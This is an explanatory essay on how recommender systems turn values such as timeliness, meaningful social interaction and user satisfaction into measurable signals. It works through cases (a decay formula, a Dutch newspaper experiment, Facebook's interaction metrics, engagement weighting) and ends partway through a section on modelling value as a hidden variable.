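# Turning Abstract Values into Measurable Signals for Machine-Learning Systems

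## How an abstract value becomes a number

Social networks, news sites, music services and online shops use recommender systems to choose which posts, videos, articles or products a person sees, usually before that person has asked for anything in particular. These systems give each candidate item a numerical score and show the items with the highest scores. The people who build and criticise them mostly talk about values, meaning things they think are worth promoting, such as timely news, satisfied users or meaningful contact between friends. Somebody has to choose a number to stand for a value before a system can use it, and that choice determines much of what other people read and watch.

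The procedure that fixes this number is called operationalisation. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a workshop the non-profit held in September 2020, describes it as turning an abstract idea into "something that can be repeatedly measured". It gives timeliness as a simple example and "meaningful social interaction", which Facebook tried to measure, as a much more complex one. It also mentions YouTube's attempt to measure user satisfaction.

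### What a recommender computes

The first recommender systems relied on ratings from users. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the Usenet discussion forums, let readers give a rating with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. Most people would not rate everything they read or watched, as Partnership on AI recounts, so designers turned to what users already did, such as clicking on a headline or buying a product. A recorded observation of this kind is a signal, meaning evidence about what a person values. The evidence is sometimes weak, since people also click on misleading headlines and regret it.

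The number of items makes the problem harder. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes the usual cascade of stages. Retrieval picks thousands of candidates from a catalogue on the scale of a billion items. A model that needs little compute cuts the thousands to hundreds, and a model that needs more compute ranks the hundreds, using richer information about each item and its fit with the user. All this takes a few hundred milliseconds. *MUSE* (2025), which covers display advertising on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, gives a similar time limit, with about a thousand candidates reaching the more compute-intensive stage. Many systems add a last stage, which *AIF* (2025) lists as re-ranking, where they can correct the order as a whole, for example when one seller or author would otherwise fill the screen.

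What the ranking models predict is behaviour. The description of the "For You" feed that X (2026) published with its code in May lists fifteen actions, among them liking a post, replying to it, lingering on it, muting its author and reporting it. For each candidate post the model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each action. A weighted sum then gives the ranking score, the number that decides a post's place in the feed:

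ranking score = (weight 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Actions that suggest dislike carry negative weights. X also lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and then sorts.

That sum combines two kinds of number. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's algorithm, points out that estimating how a user will react is a forecasting task, whereas the weights express the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Engineers can check a forecast against what the user then does, but they cannot check a weight that way. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, so a post with the same forecast 4 per cent chance of drawing a reply now earns 0.20 points for it instead of 0.54.

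Anything counted in such a sum must be available for every candidate and every user within the time limit. A panel of editors could probably judge better than any formula whether an article is timely, but no panel can read a thousand candidates in a fraction of a second. The same procedure must also produce the figures each time, so that engineers can compare this month's ranker with last month's. These requirements still apply to newer designs. Some firms have replaced the cascade with a single model that generates recommendations directly; *OneTrans-V2* gives OneRec as an example. In these systems, a ranker serves as a reward model, scoring the generated recommendations to guide the model's training.

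### From a word to a score

A system needs more than a rule against doing harm. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) explains that a rule against promoting false news leaves open which true stories to select, and that a system that works by optimising needs an objective function, a single number that it makes as large as possible. The paper's list of values for recommenders is more definite than "do good" but less definite than any particular metric, which is a number that a company computes repeatedly to judge or steer a system. Much of the public argument about recommenders takes place at this middle level, and more work is needed to turn such values into scores.

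Political scientists have had the same trouble with words like "democracy". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide the path from concept to score into four levels. The first is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to the word. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that a researcher chooses from those meanings for the purpose at hand. (A defined quality that nobody can observe directly is commonly called a construct.) The third level consists of indicators, the procedures for giving scores, and the fourth consists of the scores of individual cases. An odd score can also lead the researcher back up the levels to revise the indicator or even the definition.

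Keeping the levels apart helps people know what they are arguing about. Adcock and Collier imagine an index that gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. Someone who objects to the 5 may think that the index misapplies a definition everyone accepts, or that the definition itself leaves out something essential to democracy. Better evidence can settle the first complaint, at least in principle, but not the second. Adcock and Collier treat only the first as a question of validity, which concerns whether the scores capture the concept.

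Industrial practice follows a similar path. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) examined cases in which large platforms had changed their recommenders to serve some value, and found a common sequence. Designers identify a concept, often because something has gone wrong. They operationalise it with a concrete procedure for finding instances of it, then adjust the system to make those instances rarer or more frequent. Clickbait is one example. Recommenders optimised for clicks had rewarded catchy titles on articles with little substance. Yahoo and Facebook began to use the time a reader spent on a page before coming back, and platforms later trained classifiers on hand-labelled examples.

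Identifying the concept covers the upper two of Adcock and Collier's four levels, and operationalising it covers the lower two. The adjustment has no counterpart in their scheme. A political scientist who gives Mexico a score of 5 does little to change the country, but a platform that scores articles changes which ones people see and, eventually, which ones publishers write.

Stray and colleagues name three places where the adjustment commonly happens. In training, engineers add the metric to the model's objectives. At launch, managers track the metric for each proposed product change and favor changes that improve it. In serving, the system uses the metric to add, remove or reorder items for each request. A metric may be good enough for one of these uses but not for another. At launch, managers compare averages over many users, so scattered errors largely cancel, but in serving, each error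 puts the wrong article in front of a particular reader.

### Timeliness, worked through

Take a news site whose editors want timely recommendations. The background concept is already a little loose, since "timely" can mean recent, or newly relevant, or in time to be of use. Suppose the editors settle on recent: an article is timely to the extent that its publication lies only a short while back. The indicator is then the article's age, which is the present time minus the time of publication. Partnership on AI sketches a rule of this kind, under which posts from the last day or week count as most timely and gradually age out. One way to make "gradually" exact is exponential decay:

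timeliness = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

A new article has a timeliness score of 1, and the score halves with every half-life that passes. The editors have to choose the half-life. Suppose they choose 24 hours. Article A, a market report, is 6 hours old, so its score is 2^(−6/24), or about 0.84. Article B, an investigation, is 72 hours old, so its score is 2^(−3), or 0.125. Suppose also that the system estimates a reader's interest at 0.40 for A and 0.90 for B, and that the ranking score is the plain average of interest and timeliness.

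| Half-life | Timeliness of A | Timeliness of B | Ranking score of A | Ranking score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.84 | 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 7 days | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The market report ranks first with the shorter half-life and the investigation ranks first with the longer one, though the articles and the reader are the same in both rows. A wire service might find even 24 hours too long, and a magazine of essays might find a week too short. The editors could fit the half-life to click data, but then timeliness would only reflect what readers click on, and they wanted a separate signal to use alongside clicks.

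Large platforms also use cruder measures of timeliness. X removes posts older than a fixed threshold before it scores anything, which in effect gives each post a timeliness score of 1 or 0. Meta's *2026* (2026), a January post about the company's work with AI, bases its claim that recommendations have become "more timely" on a count of same-day Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook was showing over 25 per cent more of them than in the third quarter of 2025. Such a count would suit launch decisions, but it can also rise when people watch more videos of every age, and the post also reports growth in viewing. The share of recommended Reels that are less than a day old would be a safer measure.

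Whether the decay formula measures timeliness well depends on what the editors meant by the word. In the week before this year's tax deadline, an eleven-month-old guide to filing a return would score almost zero with a half-life of one day, yet few articles on the site would be more timely in the ordinary sense. If the editors meant "recent", the formula did what they asked, and a reader who complains wants a different definition. If they meant "useful to the reader now", age is a poor indicator, and they need another, perhaps a calendar of recurring events or a surge in searches on the subject.

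Now suppose another site rewrote a story that broke four days ago, added nothing, and posted it an hour ago. The rewrite scores 0.97 and the original report 0.06. Hardly any editor would call the rewrite fresh news, so the definition is probably not in dispute. The timestamp gives the age of the text, but the editors cared about the age of the events in it. They could group all articles about one event and date the group from the first report, but that takes an additional model, which will sometimes mistake a real development for a repetition.

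A publisher can also change the date stamp. If the publisher of article B moves its date from three days ago to this minute, the score rises from 0.125 to 1, even though the text is the same. Publishers have a reason to do this only because the score decides where the article appears. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people make the measure itself the target. The site can use the time its own software first saw the article instead of the publisher's stamp, but a determined publisher will then post the old text at a new address. Platforms consider such behaviour when they decide what to disclose. In August 2026, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X released the parameters that weigh its signals but withheld the systems that predict whether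 a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not use them to evade those rules.

### "Timely and fresh" at a Dutch newspaper

In 2019, FD Mediagroep, which publishes the Dutch financial daily *Het Financieele Dagblad*, turned timeliness into a number. Its developers, data scientists and journalists met to work out which editorial values mattered for personalised news and were feasible to build. They chose two, the ability to surprise readers and the supply of "timely and fresh" content. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) defines a measure for the second, called dynamism, as the share of items in a recommendation list that did not appear in the previous version of the list. If two of five articles are new, dynamism is 0.4.

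Although the value concerned news, dynamism measures changes to a list, so an article from last week that enters the list raises it exactly as much as one from the last hour. Dynamism is therefore a proxy, a metric that stands in for a value nobody measures directly. It was a fairly reasonable proxy at this newspaper, because the recommender only considered articles from the previous seven days. It would be much worse on a site that also recommends articles from its archive.

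In a first study, with 115 readers over one month, Lu and colleagues compared the recommender's top five articles with the five that editors highlighted on the front page. The editors' selection scored 0.32. The recommender scored 0.16 when the researchers sampled its lists at the moments when the editors changed theirs, and 0.42 when they counted every update of the recommendations. The same formula therefore puts the recommender well behind the editors or well ahead of them, depending on when the researchers compared the lists, because a reader's personal list changed rarely but by a lot. Perhaps neither figure measures what matters to readers, who notice what has changed between one visit and the next.

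Next came the adjustment, which the team made in serving. Dynamism belongs to a whole list, and computing such measures live would have slowed the page, so the team gave each article a recency score of its own and re-ranked by the average of that score and the model's confidence that the reader would click. The recency score was

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + h))

where h is the number of hours between the start of the test and the article's publication. Later articles score higher, but the curve flattens. If the logarithm is the natural one, an article from 48 hours into the test beats one from 24 hours by about 0.03, while an article from the end of the tenth day beats one from the end of the ninth by less than 0.003. The push towards newer articles must have been a good deal weaker at the end of the test than at the beginning. Exponential decay would not have had this defect, because under it a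 day's difference in age always changes the score by the same factor.

The test ran from 25 November to 4 December 2019, with 1,108 readers randomly assigned to the old or new ranking. Dynamism rose from 0.946 to 0.980, a statistically significant increase. The team measured accuracy with a standard score that approaches 1 when the articles a reader clicked are near the top of the list. This score rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in the box with the last day's news, but fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in the section for articles readers might have missed and from 0.498 to 0.474 on the page with the full list. None of these changes in accuracy was statistically significant, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the newspaper can increase dynamism without losing accuracy.

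That conclusion seems a little too strong. The test could not distinguish the differences from noise, but two of the three were declines, so a small loss remains quite possible. The newspaper picked the volunteers from its long-standing subscribers or visitors, and the test ran in a quiet month while other experiments were changing the look of the same pages. The dynamism figures describe the lists that the system produced, and the team did not ask readers whether the news had become timelier for them. The experiment shows that engineers could move the metric with a simple change and without obvious damage. To conclude that the recommendations became timelier, one must assume that turnover in the list is a good guide to timeliness, which the experiment did not test.

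### Values without a timestamp

Timeliness is the easy case because every article has a publication time. It takes no effort to collect, and an editor who doubts a score can look it up. The failures are also easy to spot, since anyone can see that a tax guide is timely in the week of the deadline, even if it was published months earlier.

No data field records satisfaction directly. One reader may finish an article pleased and another annoyed, and the pleased reader may feel differently the next morning. A company can ask readers whether they were satisfied, but only a few will answer. It can also infer satisfaction from behaviour, which it records for everybody, but that behaviour may reflect habit or irritation instead.

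A meaningful interaction is harder still to turn into a number, because it depends on what two people are to each other. The comment "congratulations" under a photograph looks the same whether it comes from the user's sister or from a stranger who posts it everywhere. When Facebook changed its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to favour meaningful interactions, it had to build the measure out of points for things it could count, such as comments and reactions. Much of the difficulty arises at the first of Adcock and Collier's levels, which newspaper editors can pass over quickly when they measure timeliness, since most of them mean roughly the same thing by "timely".

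## What people mean by a meaningful social interaction

*What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?* (Litt, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan. Each respondent described a recent interaction, rated how meaningful it had been and gave a reason. According to *Impact*, a Donders Institute blog post about the survey, only some respondents saw the word "meaningful" in their instructions, so the answers covered ordinary exchanges too. Two of the paper's four authors, Moira Burke of Facebook and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, had earlier done some of the research that drew Facebook to the idea of meaningful interaction.

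Litt and colleagues used these descriptions to define a meaningful interaction as one with an emotional, informational or tangible impact that people believe enhances their own life, the other person's life or the relationship. Comfort after bad news would count, as would a neighbour's tip about a vacant flat or a lift to the hospital. Respondents mentioned an impact in only about two thirds of the meaningful interactions, so the definition seems to describe typical meaningful interactions better than it separates them from other interactions.

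People tended to rate interactions as more meaningful when they were with friends, family or people from the community, such as neighbours. Ratings were also higher for shared activities and for synchronous interactions, in which both people take part at the same time. People were more likely to have planned the meaningful interactions in advance and to have kept photos or videos of them. These patterns held in all three countries, and interactions through a device could be just as meaningful as those in person.

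In Adcock and Collier's scheme, impact is part of the systematised concept, while the features are candidate indicators. A platform often has data on whether two users are friends and whether they replied within seconds, but not on whether a message helped anybody. The features can also be present without the impact, as when two brothers spend an hour on a video call arguing about whose turn it was to visit their mother.

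### When social media use is an interaction at all

Litt and colleagues asked about events that respondents already regarded as interactions, but much of what people do on social media may not be interaction. In *When is social media use social interaction?*, Hall proposed three conditions for social interaction: both people acknowledge that they have a relationship, they converse, and both give the exchange their attention. He then ran three studies to see how often social media use counts as social interaction.

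In the first, 116 people used Facebook, Twitter or Instagram for five or ten minutes. Afterwards, 75 per cent said they had not socially interacted with anyone. They had spent about 41 per cent of the time browsing. Those who had spent more of it chatting or writing on a friend's profile page were more likely to say they had interacted. When Hall asked about their typical use instead, half said they usually did interact, which suggests that people are more willing to count their usual use as interaction than a session they have just finished.

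The other two studies started from interactions. In one, 197 students kept a diary of their interactions with three friends for five days, and only 3.5 per cent of the 2,388 interactions they recorded took place on social media. In the other, Hall texted 54 students at random moments to ask about the previous ten minutes, and 2.1 per cent of the interactions they reported took place on social media.

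These two percentages probably understate the role of social media companies. In the last study, Hall told students to report chats inside social media apps as chat, and texts and chats made up 16.8 per cent of interactions. The diary also listed instant messages separately, and its data come from a friendship project that Hall and colleagues published in 2011. The participants were students, who mostly see their friends in person. These limitations don't affect the first study, which found that people left a feed without feeling that they had interacted with anybody.

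### Related ideas that come apart

Suppose a woman phones her father to tell him that she is seriously ill. Both would call the conversation meaningful, even though they may feel worse for days, because it brings them closer and he now knows how to help. No platform records any engagement, which is user behaviour in the normal course of using a product. Nor is either of them "satisfied" in the sense that matters to a recommender team, which is satisfaction with the product and what it showed them.

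Social connectedness and well-being are states of a person, whereas an interaction is an event between people. Hall measured connectedness by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "I feel connected to other people", and someone can agree after a week alone. For well-being, Verduyn, Ybarra and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Network Sites Enhance or Undermine Subjective Well-Being?*, use a common definition: how people feel from moment to moment and how satisfied they are with their lives. Meaningful interactions may well improve both states over time, but that is a claim about cause and effect, which researchers have to test. (Whether a given measure can tell such neighbours apart is a question of discriminant validity.)

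In *Meaningful Peer Social Interactions and Momentary Well-Being in Context*, Roshanaei, Vaid and colleagues (2024) surveyed students at an American university in the autumns of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Students received four prompts a day for three weeks. Each time, they named up to three fellow students with whom they'd had their most meaningful interactions in the past hour, and used sliders to rate their own loneliness, mood and stress. The analysis covered 2,896 students and about 130,000 responses.

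Students who had just had a meaningful interaction were less lonely (a regression coefficient of −0.019) and in a better mood (0.012), with no difference in stress. These effects are small. By comparison, the previous day's loneliness had a coefficient of 0.288 in the same set of models. The question also asked for the "most" meaningful interactions, so a student who had only dull conversations in the past hour could still name one, which would make the comparison less clear. Roshanaei and colleagues add that their methods cannot separate cause from effect, and less lonely students may have better conversations.

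Students were also lonelier after meaningful interactions by phone, video or message than after meaningful interactions in person (0.016), and direct messages accounted for most of the gap. A cross-national survey during the COVID-19 pandemic led Newson, Zhao and colleagues (2021) to the stronger conclusion in their title, *Digital contact does not promote wellbeing, but face-to-face contact does*. Litt and colleagues, however, had found that interactions through a device could be just as meaningful as those in person. If all these results hold, two equally meaningful interactions can leave people feeling differently, so a measure of meaningfulness does not necessarily measure how people feel afterward.

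### Four cases

A user announces that her mother has died, and a close friend comments "Heartbroken". This one-word comment is meaningful on almost any reading of Litt and colleagues' definition. Hall would want an exchange, so strictly the user has to reply, but he classes direct comments between friends as social interaction. In *Friends Help Friends on Facebook Feel Better*, a Carnegie Mellon news article (Spice, 2016), Burke similarly says that a sentence or two is enough if a close friend has taken the time to make it personal.

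Suppose two strangers quarrel about immigration over forty comments. They exchange conversation and give it their full attention, but they have no relationship to acknowledge, so the quarrel fails Hall's first condition. It is less clear whether it meets Litt and colleagues' definition. The quarrel has an emotional impact, but few people would say that it enhanced their lives. It would still qualify if one of the strangers learned something and was glad of it, but counting the comments can't establish whether that happened.

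A man who silently reads his sister's news about a new job has not interacted with her. Hall compares such browsing to people watching. The reading may still be good for the relationship. In *Growing Closer on Facebook*, Burke and Kraut (2014) surveyed 3,649 users about their relationships with 26,134 friends. Verduyn and colleagues report that closeness in this study grew with reading friends' posts as well as with one-on-one communication. An activity can therefore be valuable to a relationship without being an interaction, and a platform that promotes only interactions will ignore it.

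The birthday greeting is the hardest case. A former colleague taps an app's birthday reminder and sends "Happy birthday!" Hall groups such messages with routine impersonal exchanges, like buying a ticket from a clerk, because people tend to follow a script. The reminder alone doesn't disqualify the greeting as meaningful, since a paper calendar also reminds people. The same words from an old friend after six years of silence might restart the friendship, so the wording alone can't determine whether the greeting is meaningful, as with "congratulations" under a photograph.

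By number of comments, the quarrel comes first by a wide margin. Most people would probably put the condolence first.

### The argument from interaction to well-being

Facebook's interest in meaningful interactions grew out of concern about well-being. In *Hard Questions*, a December 2017 post on the company's website, Ginsberg and Burke (2017) asked whether time on social media is bad for people and answered that it depends on how people use it. They distinguished passive use, which means reading or watching without interacting, from active use, which means messaging friends or commenting on their posts. They concluded that the company should make Facebook more about social interaction and less about spending time.

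If a count of interactions is to stand in for well-being, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

1. Active use with close friends and family improves well-being.
2. Passive use harms it.
3. The additional interactions that a platform brings about by changing its feed work like those in premise 1.
4. Therefore a feed that produces more interaction produces more well-being.

Ginsberg and Burke argue for the first two premises. They do not state the third, but without it the conclusion does not follow.

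The best evidence for premise 1 comes from *Online or offline* (Burke and Kraut, 2016), which combined three monthly surveys with Facebook's logs. According to Spice, the sample was 1,910 users from 91 countries. People who received about 50 more comments than average from close friends improved by 1 to 3 per cent on life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness. Comments from acquaintances were associated with improvements of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Spice adds that one-click responses such as likes had no such effect.

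Burke and Kraut call these effects "all pretty small", but they also compare them with the effects of major life events, since well-being changes little from month to month. If the relationship is linear, one extra comment a month from a close friend would correspond to a change of between 0.02 and 0.06 per cent. The accounts also differ on depression. Burke and Kraut list it among the outcomes that did not change with comments from close friends, whereas Spice, and Ginsberg and Burke, list it among the improvements.

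The researchers controlled for age, gender and the previous month's well-being, which makes their evidence stronger than a one-time survey. But they did not assign comments at random, so an event such as a wedding or a new baby could have led to both fifty comments and a better mood.

Premise 2 has some experimental support. In a study described by Verduyn and colleagues, students used Facebook for ten minutes in a laboratory, half actively and half passively. The two groups felt the same immediately afterwards, but by the end of the day the passive group felt worse than before and worse than the active group. In a companion study, researchers asked people several times a day how they felt. After using Facebook passively "a lot", people felt 5 per cent worse than after not using it passively at all, while active use made no difference. Verduyn and colleagues attribute the harm to envy, which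 people feel when they compare themselves with others' flattering posts. They expect active use to help by building social capital, the benefits people get from their relationships, but describe the evidence for this link as "more tenuous".

Even the line between active and passive use is unclear. Verduyn and colleagues count a status update for all one's friends as active use, whereas Ginsberg and Burke say such broadcasts were not enough to help. They illustrate the harm of passive use with a finding that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. But liking a post is hardly passive, and Facebook's formula later awarded points for reactions.

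### What the later reviews found

Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, reviewed 40 survey-based studies from January 2017 to October 2021. Of these, 36 measured active or passive use in a way that no other study did. The studies yielded 172 associations with happiness, life satisfaction, mood or depression, and most studies did not support either hypothesis. The reviewers treated a correlation in a one-time survey as negligible if it was between −0.10 and 0.10. Correlations between active use and life satisfaction ranged from −0.08 to 0.26. Even at 0.26, the two share only about 7 per cent of their variation. Correlations between active use and depression ranged from −0.07 to 0.17, where a positive number means that more active users were more depressed.

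Three meta-analyses from 2019, which pool the results of many studies, also had conflicting results. According to Valkenburg and colleagues, Hancock and colleagues found that active use was associated with higher well-being, while Liu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues found contradictory associations. Only Liu and colleagues found the expected harm from passive use.

Defenders of the original argument can fairly reply that surveys measure use poorly. Burke and Kraut found only a modest correlation between the time people said they spent on Facebook and the time recorded in the logs, and such errors tend to hide real associations. Premise 1 also concerns close friends, whereas the broader hypothesis covers all active use, including posts addressed to nobody in particular. Valkenburg and colleagues also left out loneliness, one of the outcomes that improved in Burke and Kraut's study. So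 premise 1 remains plausible in its narrow form, with a small effect. Premise 2 is less plausible, because the harm seems to vary with what people read and who they are. Burke and Kraut themselves found that reading about acquaintances was associated with about 1 per cent more negative mood and no change in the other outcomes.

Premise 3 is the weakest, because none of these studies tested it. Burke and Kraut observed comments that friends chose to write under the existing feed, but did not change the feed to see who would write the extra comments. An experiment that Verduyn and colleagues describe comes closest to a test. Researchers asked people to post more status updates than usual for a week, and their loneliness fell. That is encouraging, but the participants were writing to their own friends at a researcher's request. A feed that rewards comments can also get more of them by showing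 people posts that strangers argue about. Premise 1 gives no reason to expect those comments to benefit anyone, and in the earlier studies that Burke and Kraut review, people who talked more with strangers online became more depressed.

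## Engagement: reading value from behaviour

Engagement is behaviour that occurs in the normal use of a product and that designers assume correlates with value. The comments and likes that Burke and Kraut studied are both examples. A survey answer is not engagement, because the user has to stop using the product to give it. The assumed correlation may hold for one behaviour and fail for another.

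### Why platforms use it

Engagement data is plentiful. A video service gets one signal when someone plays a video and another if that person stops watching after ten seconds. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) report that Netflix came to rely less on ratings and more on viewing because viewing data is plentiful. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative to engagement but acknowledge that models can predict engagement very accurately.

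It also costs users nothing, so the data include people who would never answer a survey. And it is hard to fake in the way that people fake answers to a researcher. Someone who wants to seem well informed can tell an interviewer that she reads the foreign news every morning, but to get that into the logs she would have to open the articles. (Publishers can fake engagement by buying clicks, which is a different problem.)

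Engagement often tracks value. Someone who plays the same song forty times probably likes it, and people tend to abandon articles that bore them.

### Does a click show value?

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, find the same assumption throughout the models that platforms build of their users. Applied to clicks, the argument runs:

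1. People choose what they value most among the options in front of them.
2. Clicks are choices.
3. Therefore people click on what they value most.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) divides premise 1 into the claims that each person has a single scale of benefit and that the person always picks the option highest on it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue against the premise with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

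*Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The paper also cites a Twitter experiment in which users' stated preferences diverged from what engagement-based ranking showed them.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that the author never wanted to watch a film of nearly four hours, and ordered it only out of a wish to be the kind of person who would. Behaviour alone cannot show whether this is true. Kleinberg and colleagues define a person's long-run preferences as the actual ones. That seems right for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys celebrity gossip and merely thinks he shouldn't.

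Premise 2 has a different weakness. People click on a headline before they have read the article, so at most they have chosen the headline. If a video starts by itself, the viewer may not have chosen it at all. Anwar and colleagues make a similar point about social feeds, where showing someone a post almost guarantees that they consume it. People also act for reasons unrelated to value. They reply because a post has angered them, or favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation politely.

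Even if both premises were true, they would support a narrower conclusion than they seem to. A user who sees five quarrels and clicks on one has shown only which of the five she prefers. Her choice also doesn't settle what the platform ought to show. Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender should withhold dieting videos from a user who has expressed a wish for them, if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos do harm.

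A click can still be evidence that the user values the item, even though the argument fails as a proof. How strong that evidence is depends on the behaviour and the circumstances.

### Two selves and one session

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how engagement and welfare can diverge. It divides each user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2". The user consumes items one after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

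Four quantities govern a visit. The average value of an item to the reflective self is v, and W is what that self gives up by not spending the time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self insists on another item with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. A visit then has two phases, one in which the reflective self still benefits and one in which it would like to leave but the impulsive self keeps going. On average:

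items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. With the invented values v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the reflective self wants five items. The table shows the effect of making the content more moreish while everything else stays the same.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Unwanted items | Net benefit |
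|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

An engineer who tracked only session length would see it nearly triple and then collapse when the user goes "cold turkey". If the engineer had instead found content that held the reflective self's interest for longer, with q at 8/9 and no moreishness, the average visit would again be nine items, but the net benefit would be 18 instead of 6. The company therefore cannot tell from session length alone which kind of improvement it has made.

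Engagement and benefit can also diverge without moreishness, when content holds the reflective self for longer but gives it less per item. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With v at 1.5, q at 0.9 and no impulsive self, the visit lasts ten items, twice the original length, but the net benefit is 5, half the original.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly as much benefit as maximising benefit directly if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A library of language lessons might nearly meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes news with celebrity quarrels probably would not.

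The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, so it fails because it misreads their behaviour, not because it is greedy. But the model is theoretical and isn't based on data. It assumes that people can estimate how much they will benefit from a visit, and it omits how past consumption changes later desire, a central feature of addiction. Real users may keep visiting long after the model's user would have quit.

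### From clicks to time spent

Clickbait exploited the weakness in premise 2, since readers chose headlines without knowing what the articles contained. Yahoo and Facebook turned to dwell time, the time spent on the page, which measures behaviour after the reader has seen the article. A misleading headline still got clicks, but readers leaving quickly now counted against it.

The repair does not change premise 1. An impulsive reader can also spend a long time on a page, and Agarwal and colleagues give time spent on clickbait as their example of impulsive behaviour. Dwell time also introduces its own errors, because a reader may find a pharmacy's closing time in eight seconds or search a rambling page for three minutes without finding it. Comparing each article with others of similar length and purpose would remove some of this error.

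YouTube chose a different remedy for clickbait titles. According to Milli and colleagues, it put less emphasis on views and more on explicit behaviours such as likes and dislikes. These are better evidence of what a viewer thought, but viewers give them less often. A designer who has both kinds of signal must decide how much weight to give each.

### Setting the weights

The usual way to combine behaviours is the weighted sum that X uses. Leaked documents from TikTok, which Milli and colleagues quote, describe one with four terms:

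ranking score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × expected playing time + w₄ × P(play)

P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight. Playing time is a duration, so w₃ also has to convert seconds into the same unit as likes. Employees normally choose such weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement.

*Choosing the Right Weights* examines which weights would be best, given three properties of each behaviour. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to perform the behaviour on a more valuable item than on a less valuable one. Noise is the variance of the model's predictions, which tends to be high for rare behaviours because the model has few examples to learn from. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for a producer to obtain the behaviour by manipulation, such as by writing a catchier title for the same video.

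The model has one user and two producers, one of whom offers the more valuable item. The user benefits when that item ranks first. Milli and colleagues prove that, if prediction errors for different behaviours are independent, the best weight for the user is proportional to

value-faithfulness ÷ variance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that clicks have a faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, while likes have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.08. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 10 and 2.5, so a click should get four times the weight of a like, even though a like is twice as faithful. With those weights, the better item ranks first about 81 per cent of the time. If the designer ignored noise and gave likes twice the weight of clicks, that would fall to about 73 per cent.

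Surprisingly, how easily a behaviour can be manipulated does not affect which weights are best for users. Both producers exert the same effort at equilibrium, so their efforts cancel out and the better item ranks first as often as before. The effort is a loss to the producers, who would be better off if the platform favoured behaviours that are hard to manipulate. This result should not reassure a platform much, because it depends on both producers finding manipulation equally difficult, and a site that specialises in misleading headlines can presumably write them more easily than a newspaper can. It also assumes that the effort does not change the item's quality.

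To test the weights, the researchers used a dataset of about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They ranked the popular links from each month of 2017 using weights estimated from the month before. They treated a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued the other five reactions by their correlation with it. Weights that accounted for noise produced more user value than either weights based on faithfulness alone or the weights Facebook was using at the time. The top links under these weights also included less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites.

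The gain in user value is weak evidence because the researchers computed it from the same kinds of reactions they used for ranking. The results for misinformation and site quality are more persuasive because they are based on judgements by fact-checkers and other experts. Still, nobody saw the new rankings, so the test cannot show how readers or publishers would have responded.

### Value as a hidden variable

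A weighted sum adds the same amount for a reply whatever else the user did. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) instead model value as a hidden variable with two states, valued and not valued, and treat behaviours as evidence about it. They applied this model to Twitter's notifications, such as those telling users that people they followed had liked a tweet. The aim is to maximise the probability that the user values the notification given everything the user did.

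No log records the hidden variable, so the researchers chose an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value they were willing to assume. Twitter let users click "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that a user who does so never values that notification. They also assumed that this click means the same thing whatever the user did beforehand, and that it does not lead to any of the other behaviours.

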